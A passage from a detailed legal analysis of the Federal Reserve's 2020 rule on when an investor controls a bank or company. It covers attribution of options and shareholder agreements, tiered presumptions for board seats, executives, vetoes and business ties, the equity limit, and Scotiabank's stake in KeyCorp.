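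The Federal Reserve rejected all of these limits. It reasoned that the holder can control the underlying shares by exercising the instrument or transferring it. It also thought many of the limits were unworkable. Suppose an investor has 20 million of a bank's 100 million shares and an option to buy 10 million new ones at $30. If only options in the money counted, its stake would be 20 percent when the shares traded at $29 and 27.3 percent at $31. A small rise in the share price could then make it a bank holding company, although the Act requires the Board's approval before an investor becomes one. The Board also said that a limit based on remote events would require a measure of remoteness, and that no such measure was practicable.

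The reply is convincing on options in the money, because investors can't apply for approval of a price rise they didn't foresee. It is weaker on the 60-day limit, for which the Board gave no separate reason. A contract usually fixes the date when an option becomes exercisable, so the investor could apply in time. The refusal to exclude remote events has the harshest results. A warrant exercisable only if the bank's capital falls below the legal minimum counts in full from the day the investor gets it, even if the bank stays healthy.

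### Instruments that escape the look-through

The rule has four exceptions, and the most important allows an investor to hold convertible stock that will never give it a vote. The terms of the stock must prevent it from becoming voting stock in the hands of the investor or any affiliate. It may become voting stock only after the investor transfers it in one of these ways:

- in a widespread public distribution
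- to the company that issued it
- in transfers that give no buyer, or group of associated buyers, 2 percent or more of any class of the company's voting securities
- to a buyer that would have more than 50 percent of every class of voting securities without the transfer

These terms address the Board's concern about transfers. If the investor could sell a 15 percent stake to one friendly buyer, and the stake gained its votes on the sale, the investor could decide who got those votes. Under the exception, the votes go either to many small holders or to someone who already has a majority. The Board took the exception from its 2008 policy statement. With this stock, an investor can put far more money into a bank than its voting percentage suggests, and can still sell shares that are worth as much to buyers as ordinary ones.

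An agreement to buy shares doesn't count until the purchase closes. Otherwise a company that signed a contract for 30 percent of a bank would have control at once, before it could ask for the Board's approval. This exception covers the promise to sell, but not promises about how the bank is run before closing. A seller who agreed to vote as the buyer directed on all matters during that time, as in the 1974 staff opinion, would still give the buyer control of the shares.

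Rights that only let an investor maintain its percentage are also exempt. Suppose a company owns 9 million of a bank's 100 million shares and has the right to take part in future issues. If the bank issues 50 million more shares and the company buys 4.5 million of them, it owns 13.5 million out of 150 million, which is still 9 percent. If the right had allowed it to buy 10 million, its stake could have risen above 9 percent, and the exemption would not have applied.

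The last exception covers preferred stock whose holders can vote for directors only after the company has missed dividends for six or more quarters. The stock counts as nonvoting until the holders can use that right. The Board left this exception out of its proposal but added it after commenters pointed out that it matched precedent. If holders could vote after only four missed quarters, the stock would generally count as a voting security from the day of issue, even if the company never missed a payment.

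### Whose shares count as the investor's

A company controls shares if it owns them, can vote them or can sell them. A manager who can sell a client's shares therefore controls them, even if the manager can't vote them. The Federal Reserve resisted most requests for exceptions, including one for shares in companies that banking groups own as merchant banking investments.

A trustee is exempt for the bank shares it holds unless it has sole discretion over the votes. Under the staff's reading in the Federal Reserve Board's *Frequently Asked Questions about Regulation Y*, a trustee has sole discretion if it can act alone on even one matter that comes to a vote. A trustee that needs someone else's agreement on every voting decision, as one of several co-trustees does, does not have sole discretion. Under the 2020 rule, this condition applies only to shares in banks, savings associations and their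 holding companies, so a trustee with full discretion over shares in a software company is exempt.

Shares held by a subsidiary count in full toward its parent's stake, no matter how little of the subsidiary the parent owns. If an investor holds 3 percent of a bank, and a company in which it has 30 percent of the votes holds another 8 percent, the investor is treated as holding 11 percent. Shares that belong to a company outside the group generally don't count. The Board proposed stating this in the rule but dropped the sentence to avoid implying that there were no exceptions. For instance, an investor with an option to buy shares from an unrelated company would control those shares.

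#### Agreements between shareholders

If an investor makes an agreement that restricts another shareholder's rights over their shares "in any manner", the investor controls those shares too. Suppose a company with 6 percent of a bank gets the founder, who has 30 percent, to promise not to sell without its consent. The company is now counted as having 36 percent and controls the bank, although it can't tell the founder how to vote. The founder still controls the 30 percent too, because the rule allows several people to control the same shares. If two companies with 15 percent each agreed to vote together, each would be counted as having 30 percent.

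Eight kinds of restriction are exempt. Three are common in private companies. They give the investor the first chance to buy if the other shareholder wants to sell, the right to join in the sale, or the right to require the shareholder to sell to an outside buyer once a majority of holders has agreed to sell. Two more apply while an acquisition is pending. The seller can promise not to transfer the shares to anyone else, and a shareholder can promise to vote for the deal or against rival ones. Both promises must end within a reasonable time. The other three cover shares pledged as collateral for a genuine loan, short-term proxies that the shareholder can revoke, and agreements to protect the company's tax status or tax benefits.

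The Board received very few comments on this part and adopted it as proposed. It is still strict, because an agreement that is not on the list can multiply an investor's percentage even if the agreement has nothing to do with running the bank.

#### Directors, managers and their families

An investor that controls at least 5 percent of any class of the target's voting securities is also treated as controlling the target shares held by the investor's own directors, senior managers and controlling shareholders, and by the immediate families of all three. A controlling shareholder is anyone with at least 25 percent of a class of the investor's voting securities. The Federal Reserve explained in 2019 that a company's managers are well placed to coordinate with one another and the company, and to vote as a bloc.

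A company's counted stake can therefore jump when its own holding reaches 5 percent. For example, if a company owns 4.9 percent of a bank and its directors privately own another 10 percent, only the 4.9 percent counts. If the company buys enough shares to reach 5 percent, the directors' shares count too, and its stake becomes 15 percent.

An exception covers companies that are minor partners in a family's investment. It applies if the company has less than 15 percent of every class of voting securities, while its directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their families have at least half of every class. Citing the appeals court case *Vickars-Henry* (1980), the Board takes the view that the individuals are then really in control and the company is not an important means of their control. The results can look odd, because a larger family stake can reduce the company's percentage.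 If a family that owns a company also has 45 percent of a bank, and the company has 6 percent, the company's percentage is 51 and it becomes a bank holding company. If the family has 55 percent instead, the company's percentage is 6.

The 2019 proposal would have kept a separate, rebuttable presumption of control for a company that held 5 percent of the voting shares and reached 25 percent when its managers' shares were added. The final rule dropped this presumption because attributing the managers' shares to the company has nearly the same effect. Attribution is harder to challenge, however, because a company that reaches 25 percent this way meets the voting test itself, which cannot be rebutted. The company can then avoid a finding of control only if the Board decides, on the facts of the case, that it does not control some of those shares. The Board reserved the power to decide either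 way who controls particular shares, but described that power as one for rare circumstances.

These rules are cumulative. The table continues the example of the investor with 4 million of a bank's 100 million shares and warrants for 8 million more. It adds shares held by the investor's subsidiary, by the investor's chief executive, and by a founder of the bank who has promised not to sell without the investor's consent.

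| Holding added | Investor's shares (millions) | Total shares (millions) | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own 4 million shares | 4 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Warrants for 8 million | 12 | 108 | 11.1 |
| Subsidiary's 2 million | 14 | 108 | 13.0 |
| Chief executive's 3 million | 17 | 108 | 15.7 |
| Founder's 10 million | 27 | 108 | 25.0 |

The investor has control even though it owns 4% of the shares. The easiest way to end that control is to change the agreement with the founder. If the investor replaced its veto over sales with a right to make the first offer, the founder's shares would no longer count toward its percentage, which would fall to 15.7%.

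## Board seats, executives and veto rights at 5, 10 and 15 percent

The Federal Reserve's 2020 rule sets out which other ties to a company, at a given percentage of the votes, lead it to presume that an investor has control. The Act's voting thresholds, at 5 and 25 percent, leave open whether an investor between them has control. The Federal Reserve infers that an investor near 25 percent is more likely to have a controlling influence than one near 5 percent, and it found the same in its past cases. It therefore set tiers at 5, 10 and 15 percent, with fewer or weaker ties needed to presume control at each higher tier.

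### The presumptions at each tier

The table lists every presumption in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) that depends on a tier. A presumption that starts at one tier also applies to investors with more votes, so an investor with 16 percent has to check all three columns. One match is enough for the Board to presume control. A dash means the tier adds nothing.

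| Tie to the target | From 5 percent of the votes | From 10 percent | From 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board of directors | Investor's representatives hold 25 percent or more | – | – |
| Directors' powers | Investor's representatives can make or block major operational or policy decisions | – | – |
| Contests for seats | – | Investor proposes opposing candidates who, with its existing representatives, would hold 25 percent or more of the seats | – |
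| Committees | – | Investor's representatives hold more than 25 percent of a committee that can bind the target | – |
| Chair | – | – | Investor's representative chairs the board of directors |
| Chief executive | Employee or director of the investor holds the post | – | – |
| Senior managers | Two or more are employees or directors of the investor | – | Any one is |
| Contracts | Investor has any limiting contractual right | – | – |
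| Business with the target | 10 percent or more of the target's annual revenue or expenses | 5 percent or more, or any business not on market terms | 2 percent or more |

Only two kinds of limit tighten as the stake grows. The amount of business the investor may do with the target falls at each tier, because business that matters to the target gives the investor leverage. The number of senior managers the investor can supply falls from one to none. The limits on board seats, the chief executive and contracts apply from 5 percent and stay the same, so an investor with 24 percent of the votes may have as large a share of the seats as one with 6 percent. Commenters preferred a fixed limit on seats to a scale on which larger shareholders would get fewer.

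The Board treats each group of companies as a whole because a subsidiary generally does what its parent tells it to do. An investor with 6 percent of a bank holding company is therefore presumed to control it if one of the investor's employees is chief executive of any company in the group, even a small leasing firm. The Board makes an exception for joint ventures, treating a company that the investor and the target both control as a subsidiary of the investor only. The investor's employees can run the joint venture without triggering the presumption, but its business with the target counts as the investor's own.

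### Directors

The 2020 rule reaches much further than the statute's director test. It covers an investor with 5 percent of the votes whose representatives hold a quarter or more of the board seats. Without being covered, such an investor can have one seat on a board of five to eight directors, two on a board of nine to twelve, three on a board of thirteen to sixteen, and none on a board of four or fewer. This can be a problem for a bank that invests in a start-up and wants a seat on its three-person board.

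A resignation can also push an investor over the limit. If an investor has two of nine seats and one of the other directors leaves, its representatives make up a quarter of the remaining eight. The rule doesn't specify whether an empty seat counts toward the total.

#### Who counts as a representative

A director representative is anyone who represents the investor's interests by serving on the target's board. The rule gives three examples of people who generally qualify: the investor's current officers, employees and directors; people who held one of those positions within the past two years; and people whom the investor nominated or proposed for the seat. Under the third example, a retired judge who has never worked for the investor usually counts toward the investor's board seats if the investor proposed her.

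The Board had proposed a wider definition that included the investor's agents and the immediate families of its agents, employees and directors. Commenters objected that a large company would struggle to keep track of its employees' relatives, and the Board left out both agents and relatives. Some commenters also worried that the definition would cover a director whose name the investor had merely suggested to the target's nominating committee. The final wording doesn't clearly exempt such a director, since a suggestion could count as a proposal. The investor could still argue that the director doesn't meet the main definition, which requires the director to represent the investor's interests.

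Nonvoting observers do not count as director representatives, so an investor that already has as many board seats as it can safely hold may also send observers to board meetings. The rule sets no limit on the number of observers.

#### Directors with extra power

A minority of directors can block a decision if the company requires a supermajority for it or gives an individual director a veto. If a nine-member board needs eight votes to approve a merger, any two directors can stop it. An investor with 5 percent of the votes and two representatives on that board is presumed to control the company because its representatives can block major decisions, even though they hold less than a quarter of the seats.

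Committee seats can also lead the Board to presume control. Suppose an investor has 12 percent of a bank's votes and two of its nine directors. That is 22 percent of the seats, so the Board doesn't presume control if the investor has no other ties. But if one of the two directors joins a three-member credit committee that can approve large loans without going back to the other directors, the investor has a third of a committee that can bind the bank, and the Board presumes control.

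The bank could solve this by adding a fourth member to the committee. The presumption applies when an investor has more than 25 percent of a committee's seats, so one seat in four is acceptable there, though it would be too many on the full board of directors. The bank could also make the committee purely advisory, because the presumption covers only committees that can act for the company. Some commenters wanted to allow investors up to half the seats on a binding committee. The Board kept the limit at a quarter because such a committee has nearly the same power as the board of directors over matters it can decide alone.

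The same investor's representative could chair the bank's board of directors without triggering a presumption of control, because the restriction on chairing the board starts at 15 percent. The Federal Reserve Board regards the chair as a leader of the company who may have extra powers, such as setting the agenda. Commenters suggested more lenient treatment for listed companies, which face stricter governance standards, and for companies with many independent directors, who can restrain the chair. The Federal Reserve Board refused because these distinctions would have complicated the rule, and because whether a company qualified could change without any action by the investor, for example if the company went public or replaced its independent directors.

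#### Contested elections

An investor with 10 percent or more is also presumed to control the company if it proposes candidates against those of management or the board, and its candidates and existing representatives would together fill at least a quarter of the seats. The presumption applies once the investor proposes them, whether or not they win. If it already had one representative on a nine-member board, it could propose one opposing candidate without triggering the presumption, but not two. An investor with 8 percent can contest every seat, but winning a quarter of them would trigger the ordinary presumption on seats.

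The Board described this presumption as consistent with its precedents. That fits poorly with its Cavendes letter of 1982, which treated the investor's fight with management as a sign that the investor lacked control. Both views have some merit. An investor that could already get its way would not need a contest, but directors who fear losing their seats may give in to the investor before anyone votes.

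### Executives

Executives run the company and recommend policies to its directors, who often follow their advice. The Federal Reserve Board therefore sees an executive who also works for a large shareholder as a way for that shareholder to influence the company.

The Federal Reserve Board presumes that an investor with at least 5 percent of a company's votes controls it if one of the investor's employees or directors is the company's chief executive. An investor with less than 15 percent can have one of its employees or directors hold another senior management job at the company, such as chief financial officer, without triggering the presumption. If the investor's stake reaches 15 percent, the Board will presume control unless that person gives up either the job at the company or the position with the investor.

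The rule defines a senior manager as anyone who takes part in major policymaking at the company, or has the authority to, other than as a director. An adviser with no formal rank would count if she helped set the company's lending policy, while a vice president who only carried it out would not. Commenters asked for a clearly identifiable group of posts instead. The Federal Reserve Board acknowledged that its definition was imprecise and said it would consider clarifying it after gaining more experience. The answers its staff have published since then don't address the definition.

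The Board did not limit the number of junior employees an investor can share with a target, because sharing them doesn't increase the investor's influence over the target's policy. A bank could lend a start-up ten software engineers without triggering these presumptions.

The executive presumptions cover only people who currently work for the investor or sit on its board. They would not apply to a manager who resigned from the investor on Friday and became the target's chief executive on Monday. The two-year rule for former employees applies only to directors, so she would generally count as one of the investor's representatives if she also joined the target's board. This difference is hard to justify, because a chief executive who recently left the investor may be as loyal to it as a director who did, and has more power to act on that loyalty.

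### Vetoes and other contract rights

An investor with 5 percent of the votes is presumed to control the company if it has even one limiting contractual right. The rule defines this as a contractual right that would let the investor significantly restrict, directly or indirectly, the company's discretion over operational and policy decisions. The presumption applies even if the investor has never used the right.

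The rule includes two lists of examples, neither of them complete. A right is likely to count as limiting if it lets the investor restrict, or strongly influence, decisions about:

- entering a new line of business or leaving an existing one
- hiring, firing or paying senior managers
- merging, or buying and selling subsidiaries and other assets
- how the target spends the money that the investor put in
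- paying dividends
- issuing shares or debt that rank below the investor's own
- offering shares to the public
- choosing an auditor or investment banker

A requirement to meet a financial target, such as a maximum ratio of debt to equity, is also on this list.

The following rights generally don't count as limiting:

- a veto over new securities that rank ahead of the investor's own
- access to the information that ordinary shareholders can usually get
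- consultation at reasonable intervals
- notice of important events
- the same contractual rights as other investors, where this is standard in the market
- the chance to buy enough new shares to keep the same percentage

Under the lists, a bank can promise to consult an investor regularly about its plans, including its choice of chief executive, but it can't give the investor a veto over the appointment. The lists do allow some vetoes that protect the investor's own claim, such as a veto over new shares that rank ahead of the investor's, because those shares would reduce what it could recover if the bank failed. New shares that rank below the investor's wouldn't reduce that amount, so a veto over them mainly gives the investor power over how the bank raises money.

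Many commenters said the first list included standard protections for investors, such as a veto over a merger or the sale of a major subsidiary. Some wanted the presumption to start at 10 percent, and others wanted to remove it. The Board kept the lists and the 5 percent threshold. It reasoned that a contract can let an investor with few votes cause or prevent decisions that would otherwise belong to the directors or the other shareholders.

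There is a good argument for treating vetoes more strictly than board seats. A director has one vote among several and must act in the company's interest, while an investor with a contractual veto can usually stop a decision alone and for its own reasons. But this doesn't explain why a veto over the choice of auditor should create the same presumption of control as a veto over the hiring of a chief executive. A right counts only if it significantly restricts the target, so an investor could argue that a minor veto doesn't count, but this is harder to argue for the choice of auditor because the rule lists it among the rights that do.

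#### Loans and limits on activities

These rights are common in loan agreements. A lender may require a borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash, or forbid it to sell important assets until it has repaid the loan. The Board doesn't presume control from such terms if the lender has less than 5 percent of the votes. Otherwise it would have to presume that banks control many of their ordinary borrowers.

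The result changes if the lender's group also owns shares. Suppose a bank lends $20 million to a payments start-up on standard terms, which include a minimum cash balance, and the bank's venture capital arm buys 6 percent of the start-up's voting shares. Together, these create a presumption of control. The venture capital arm could avoid the presumption by buying 4.9 percent instead. Commenters warned that banks would be unable to lend to companies in which their affiliates had invested. Some proposed an exception for market-standard loans with several lenders if the investor had less than 15 percent of the votes. The Federal Reserve Board declined because a term restricts the borrower just as much in a standard loan as in any other contract, and its staff repeated this position in guidance published in September 2020.

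A bank holding company may want a start-up it invests in to stay within the activities that the Act allows. If it requires this by contract, it gains a limiting contractual right, because the contract stops the start-up from entering some new lines of business. The holding company could then count as controlling the start-up because it tried to comply with the law. In the same guidance, the staff suggest a contract that instead lets the holding company sell back, reduce or restructure its investment if the start-up enters a forbidden business, as long as the terms are reasonable and don't punish the start-up.

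The Board exempted some contract rights during mergers. A buyer with 5 percent or more of the votes can require the target to keep running its business normally until the deal closes, if the deal is a merger or a controlling investment that the parties reasonably expect to close within a year. It can also require the target to take steps necessary for closing.

The Board left unresolved how to treat a veto that investors hold as a group. Investors in a start-up often share a veto that they can use only if the holders of a majority of the group's shares agree. An investor that owns 60 percent of those shares can use the veto alone, while one that owns 10 percent cannot. Commenters asked for an exception for investors that can't use the veto alone. The Board answered that it wanted to avoid undue complexity, and advised companies to ask its staff about particular cases.

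### Combining ties that are each within the limits

Each presumption combines the investor's votes with one kind of tie, and none adds up several ties that are each just below their limits. For example, an investor might have 9.9 percent of a bank's votes and two of its nine directors, including the chair. One of the investor's employees might be the bank's chief financial officer, and the investor might supply services that make up 9 percent of the bank's annual expenses. If it has no vetoes, none of the tiered presumptions applies, and because it has less than 10 percent of the votes, the Board presumes that it does *not* control the bank.

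By contrast, an investor with 5 percent of the votes and a significant veto over dividends is presumed to control the bank, even if it has no board seats, shares no managers with the bank and does no business with it. This investor almost certainly has less influence than the first investor.

Before 2020, the Board would have weighed all of the first investor's ties together. It still can, but it generally doesn't expect to find control when no presumption applies, so an investor that stays within every limit is unlikely to be found to control the company. This makes the rule easier to use, but it also lets a well-advised investor gain influence that the Board might once have questioned.

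### What the Board relaxed

The Board's 2020 rule extended the presumption of noncontrol to some holders of up to 10 percent and relaxed earlier practice on three other points, including the limit on directors. Under the Board's 2008 policy statement, an investor with more than 10 percent of the votes could often have only one or two directors, regardless of the size of the target's board. The 2020 rule allows the investor any number below a quarter of the board, such as three of thirteen directors.

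The second change is that asking other shareholders for their proxies triggers a presumption of control only in contested elections of directors. Before the 2020 rule, the Board had concerns about any investor with at least 10 percent that asked for proxies, whatever the issue. A shareholder with 12 percent can now campaign against a merger or for a change in executive pay without triggering a presumption, even if it persuades most of the other shareholders.

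The third concerns threats to sell. Suppose an investor with 12 percent of a bank threatened to sell all its shares unless the bank closed a failing business. Under the earlier practice, the Board would have seen this as a possible attempt to control the bank. The Board decided not to include a presumption of control for such threats because unhappy investors should be able to leave and the possibility of their leaving helps discipline managers.

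The law firm Cleary Gottlieb pointed out that the 2020 rule also made the Board's approach less flexible in places. In its view, the Board codified some positions it had not applied consistently before and replaced some case-by-case judgments with bright-line rules. An investor might once have persuaded the Board's staff that a particular veto was harmless in context, but under the 2020 rule it may first have to overcome a presumption of control.

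### Why the tiers ignore the other shareholders

The influence of a 12 percent stake depends on who owns the rest of the company. Managers will probably listen carefully to the investor if no other shareholder has more than 1 percent, but the investor may have little influence if a founder has 60 percent. The Federal Reserve accepted that both assumptions could be reasonable and considered separate presumptions for widely held companies and for companies with a majority owner.

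Some commenters wanted to exempt every smaller investor when another shareholder had a majority, or even a large enough minority. Others wanted to allow smaller investors more ties, especially business ties, when there was a larger shareholder. Still others supported keeping the same tiers for every company, arguing that exceptions would complicate the rule.

The Board agreed with the third group. It was concerned about the added complexity and, again, that an investor's status could change through no action of its own. For example, an investor might buy a stake in a closely held bank and stay within the limits. If the other large owners later sold their shares to the public, the investor could exceed a stricter set of limits for widely held companies.

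The tiers already expose investors to that risk. A resignation can raise an investor's share of the board seats, and a fall in the target's revenue can raise the share of revenue that comes from the investor. The stronger reason is that an investor knows its own votes, seats and contracts but may not know who else owns the target or whether some of those owners act together.

An investor with a majority owner above it can still use that fact to rebut a presumption of control. But according to a law firm's note on JD Supra, a legal commentary website, neither the rule nor the Board's explanation offers much help on how to rebut one. Before the Board adopted the rule, the law firm Goodwin (2019) wrote that control proceedings were rare and that investors often treated the existing presumptions as bright lines, arranging their deals to avoid them and consulting the Board's staff instead of relying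 on a hearing. For such investors, a rebuttable presumption works much like a prohibition.

### Stakes just under the lines

The tiers give investors reasons to stop just short of particular percentages:

- At 4.9 percent, no tiered presumption applies, so the investor can have vetoes and loan terms that would be risky with a larger stake.
- At 9.9 percent, it can still have the presumption of noncontrol. It can also contest director elections freely and do business worth almost 10 percent of the target's revenue and expenses.
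- At 14.9 percent, it can still supply one senior manager, and its representative can chair the board of directors. Its business has to stay below 5 percent of the target's revenue and expenses.
- At 24.9 percent, it avoids the statutory voting test, but it can't supply any senior managers or the chair, and its business has to stay below 2 percent.

The Canadian bank Scotiabank planned its investment in KeyCorp, a bank holding company in Cleveland, Ohio, in two stages that would take its stake to just below 5 percent and then just below 15 percent. *Scotiabank to make a strategic minority investment in KeyCorp* (2024), a note by the Canadian law firm Torys, gives the terms announced on 12 August 2024. Scotiabank agreed to buy about 163 million shares at $17.17 each, for a total of about $2.8 billion. It would spend $0.8 billion on 4.9 percent of KeyCorp's common stock once the waiting period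 for antitrust review had ended. If the Federal Reserve approved, it would spend the other $2 billion to raise its stake to about 14.9 percent.

The first purchase kept Scotiabank's stake below 5 percent, the limit on how much of another bank's voting shares a bank holding company may hold without the Board's approval. The Act treats foreign banks with US operations similarly. Scotiabank completed this purchase on 30 August, less than three weeks after the announcement. KeyCorp (2024) announced on 13 December that the Federal Reserve had approved the rest of the investment. According to the trade publication Banking Dive, the two companies had expected to wait until the first quarter of 2025. The approval allowed Scotiabank to hold up to 14.99 percent and cleared the way for it to nominate two directors.

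Those terms fit the 2020 rule closely. Two representatives make up less than a quarter of any board with at least nine members. Staying below 15 percent also left Scotiabank more room to do business with KeyCorp. If a bank had annual revenue of $5 billion, an investor with 14.9 percent of the votes could account for almost $250 million of it, or 5 percent, without triggering the business presumption. An investor with 15 percent of the votes would have to stay below $100 million, or 2 percent. The same 5 and 2 percent limits apply separately to the bank's expenses.

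On the announced figures, KeyCorp would have about 1,094 million shares after the deal. If it then bought back a little over 7 million of them, less than 1 percent, and Scotiabank sold none of its own, Scotiabank's stake would reach 15 percent. An investor just below a threshold has to watch the company's buybacks and may have to sell some shares when they happen.

### Guidance and changes since 2020

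According to Troutman Pepper's *Federal Reserve's Revised Control Framework Now Effective and New FAQs Issued* (2020), the Board's staff published four answers to common questions on the day the rule took effect, two of which covered loan terms and activity limits. The answers are staff interpretations that the Board has generally not approved.

Another answer covers investments made before the 2020 rule. The Board did not exempt them or give investors time to adjust, because it regarded the rule as broadly consistent with its existing practice. But it said it didn't expect to reopen arrangements that the Federal Reserve had already reviewed, unless they had changed materially. Investors could ask the staff what to do about arrangements that had not been reviewed. The staff will not require changes to such an arrangement if it was based on a reasonable reading of the Board's precedents when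 the parties made it.

In March 2021, the staff added an answer for asset managers, whose funds can hold large stakes in many banks at once. An asset manager that is not part of a banking group can ask for written relief from a presumption of control. It generally has to accept stricter limits than the rule's own on matters such as director representatives and proxy campaigns, and in return it may exceed the usual limits in a few narrow respects, including how much business it does with the bank.

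The tiers have not changed. In February 2026, *Control proceedings* in the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the presumptions as the Board had adopted them. The amendments to Regulation Y that the Federal Reserve (2026) listed in its November bulletin concern stress tests for large banks. The tiers could apply more widely if the Board extends Regulation Y's approach to control to Regulation O, the rule on insider lending. The Federal Reserve (2026) accepted comments on its proposal to revise that rule until 4 November.

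## Business ties, total equity and management contracts

An investor without a board seat or a veto can still influence a company that depends on the investor's business, capital or management. The 2020 rule has presumptions of control for each of these. Business ties create a presumption only if the investor also has at least 5 percent of the votes. Even an investor with no votes can be presumed to control a company if it holds a third of the company's equity, runs the company under a contract, or includes the company in its own accounts.

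### Business with the target

When the Federal Reserve proposed the rule in 2019, it explained how ordinary business relationships can give an investor influence over a company. An investor that is also a major supplier, customer or lender can threaten to end or change the relationship unless the company does what the investor wants. The threat carries more weight if the company depends on the business, and an investor with a sizeable voting stake can combine the threat with its votes.

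The Board therefore presumes that an investor with at least 5 percent of a company's votes controls it if business between the two reaches 10 percent of the company's annual revenue or expenses. The threshold falls to 5 percent for investors with at least 10 percent of the votes, and to 2 percent for those with at least 15 percent. Suppose a payments company has annual revenue of $200 million and expenses of $150 million. To avoid the presumption, a bank with 12 percent of its votes must buy less than $10 million of services from it each year and sell it less than $7.5 million. If the bank's stake rose to 15 percent, those limits would fall to $4 million and $3 million.

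The figures normally come from the target's consolidated income statement for the previous fiscal year, and revenue means gross income, before any expenses. The Board adds up all the business between the two groups of companies, so an investor can't stay under a limit by dividing its contracts among subsidiaries. Interest on loans counts too, and the Board turned down a request to exclude loans made at arm's length. If a start-up with annual expenses of $20 million pays $1.2 million in interest to a bank that has 10 percent of its votes, the interest alone is 6 percent of expenses, and the Board would presume control even if the loan agreement contained no limiting contractual rights.

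An investor with 10 percent of the votes is presumed to control a company if it does business of any size with the company on terms that differ from the market's. The Board gives a different reason for this presumption, which is that an investor that gets better terms than the market offers probably has significant influence already. But the presumption also covers terms that are worse for the investor. If such an investor sold software to a bank below the market price, it would be presumed to control the bank, although the discount is poor evidence that it can tell the bank what to do.

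Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve's Final Rule on "Control"* (2020) points out that the Board set no standard for deciding what counts as market terms. The firm still considers the presumption a sensible simplification. Under its 2008 policy statement, the Board had also expected a noncontrolling investor's contracts to be nonexclusive and to let the target leave without a penalty. The 2020 presumption includes neither condition.

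### Whose revenue and expenses count

The 2019 proposal measured the business between an investor and a target company against the finances of both. Suppose a small software firm owned 6 percent of a large bank, and the bank's purchases from the firm made up 40 percent of the firm's sales but only 0.1 percent of the bank's expenses. Under the proposal, the Board would have presumed that the firm controlled the bank. Commenters objected that a contract can be vital to the investor without mattering to the target.

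The Board accepted the objection. It reasoned that a contract that is important to the investor may give it a motive to seek influence, but not necessarily the ability. The final rule therefore ignores the investor's revenue and expenses. In the example, the bank is more likely to have power over the firm than the other way round. Cleary Gottlieb expected the change to make little practical difference, because few investments, if any, had failed because a contract was important to the investor.

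Commenters also asked the Board to count only the target's revenue. They argued that a large expense seldom brings influence, except in uncommon cases such as when the relationship is hard to replace. The Board kept the target's expenses in the test because an investor can use any relationship that matters to the target as leverage, whether it is a cost or a source of income.

The Board is right that suppliers can have leverage, but a supplier's share of a bank's expenses is a poor measure of it. A bank might spend 3 percent of its budget on office cleaning and be able to replace the contractor within a week, but spend 1 percent on the software that records every deposit and need years to replace it. In a footnote to its explanation, the Board reserved the power to raise concerns about a relationship with "special qualitative significance" even if the amounts are below the limits. An example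 is a relationship that is difficult to replace and necessary for core functions, though the footnote doesn't specify how difficult replacement has to be. A supplier that owns 12 percent of a bank therefore can't rely on staying below the limits to rule out such concerns.

### Whether the limits are too low

Many commenters wanted much higher limits. The table compares the rule's limits with one set of alternatives, all as percentages of the target's annual revenue or expenses.

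| Investor's share of the votes | Limit in the 2020 rule | Commenters' alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to less than 10 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 to less than 15 percent | 5 percent | 33 percent |
| 15 to less than 25 percent | 2 percent | 25 percent |

Others wanted no limit on business ties for investors with less than 15 percent of the votes, or higher limits when the target had a larger business partner. Some argued that the Board had confused influence over a business relationship with influence over a company. A big customer can often negotiate a lower price without any say in who the company hires or what else it sells.

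A few commenters proposed dropping the percentages and presuming control only if an investor threatened to end or change its business with the target in order to influence the target's management. The Board replied that such threats may be relevant in a particular case but that a presumption about them would complicate the rule. The proposal would also miss cases where a company gives in before the investor has to threaten anything.

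The Board defended its figures as reasonable and generally consistent with its past practice. But in 2019 it had acknowledged that its precedents on business ties varied significantly with the facts, and that the new limits might be more permissive than some of them. It also gave no evidence that business worth 2 percent of revenue provides leverage. The best argument for such a low figure is that an investor with 15 percent of the votes already has considerable influence and may not need much more to gain control. That supports a lower limit for larger shareholders, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 2 percent rather than 5 or 10.

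The limits are hardest on young companies. A bank that is a start-up's first large customer might provide $150,000 of its $1 million in annual revenue, or 15 percent. If the bank also has 5 percent of the votes, the Board will presume that it controls the start-up. Commenters suggested measuring a start-up's revenue over a longer period, or ignoring business ties during its first several years. They also asked for a grace period for investors that exceeded a limit, and for exceptions for volatile referral fees and for nonexclusive services that other suppliers could provide.

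The Board refused all of these requests. It wanted general standards based on familiar accounting principles, and it thought exceptions would make the rule much more complex. It also thought annual figures would smooth out enough day-to-day changes in business for companies to manage. This doesn't answer the point about start-ups, whose dependence on a first customer often ends when they find others. But the customer does have leverage while that dependence lasts, and the Board could have refused the exception on that ground alone.

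A bank that wants to invest in a start-up and also be its main customer can avoid the limits on business ties by buying 4.9 percent of the votes and taking any further investment as nonvoting stock, up to the separate limit on total equity. According to Cleary Gottlieb, banks with larger voting stakes will probably keep their business well below the limits in case of unexpected changes.

### The one-third limit on total equity

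The Board presumes control if an investor has one-third or more of the target's total equity, whatever its share of the votes. The Board reasons that a company pays attention to a large shareholder, even one that can't vote. The company wants to keep its capital stable and may need to raise more, and if an unhappy investor sells a large block of shares, other investors may take it as a bad sign. A large investor also has more money at stake, and so more reason to seek influence.

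The 2019 proposal, following the 2008 policy statement, would have set a lower cap of 25 percent of total equity for investors with at least 15 percent of the votes. The Board dropped this cap from the final rule because it wanted a simpler test and decided that nonvoting equity should not have the same 25 percent limit that the Act sets for votes. An investor can now hold 24.9 percent of the votes and just under a third of the total equity. Some commenters had asked for caps of 40 percent for investors with between 10 and 15 percent of the votes and 50 percent for those with less. Others wanted an exception when another shareholder had enough votes to resist the investor. The Board adopted neither suggestion.

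The calculation starts from shareholders' equity, which is what remains on a company's balance sheet after subtracting its debts from its assets. Accounting rules allocate part of this amount to each class of preferred stock, generally the sum that its holders have a right to receive before the common shareholders if the company closes. Everything else belongs to the common stock, including the profits or losses the company has accumulated. The regulation then uses these formulas:

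total equity percentage = (investor's common equity + investor's preferred equity) ÷ issuer shareholders' equity

investor's common equity = (common shares held ÷ common shares outstanding) × equity not allocated to preferred stock

investor's preferred equity = (preferred shares held ÷ preferred shares outstanding) × equity allocated to that class

An investor with several classes of preferred stock calculates its share of the equity in each class and adds the results. Any negative figure counts as zero. In the Board's example, a company has $10 million of equity in common stock and $1 million in preferred stock. An investor with 10 percent of the common and 5 percent of the preferred has $1 million plus $50,000 of the $11 million total, or 9.5 percent.

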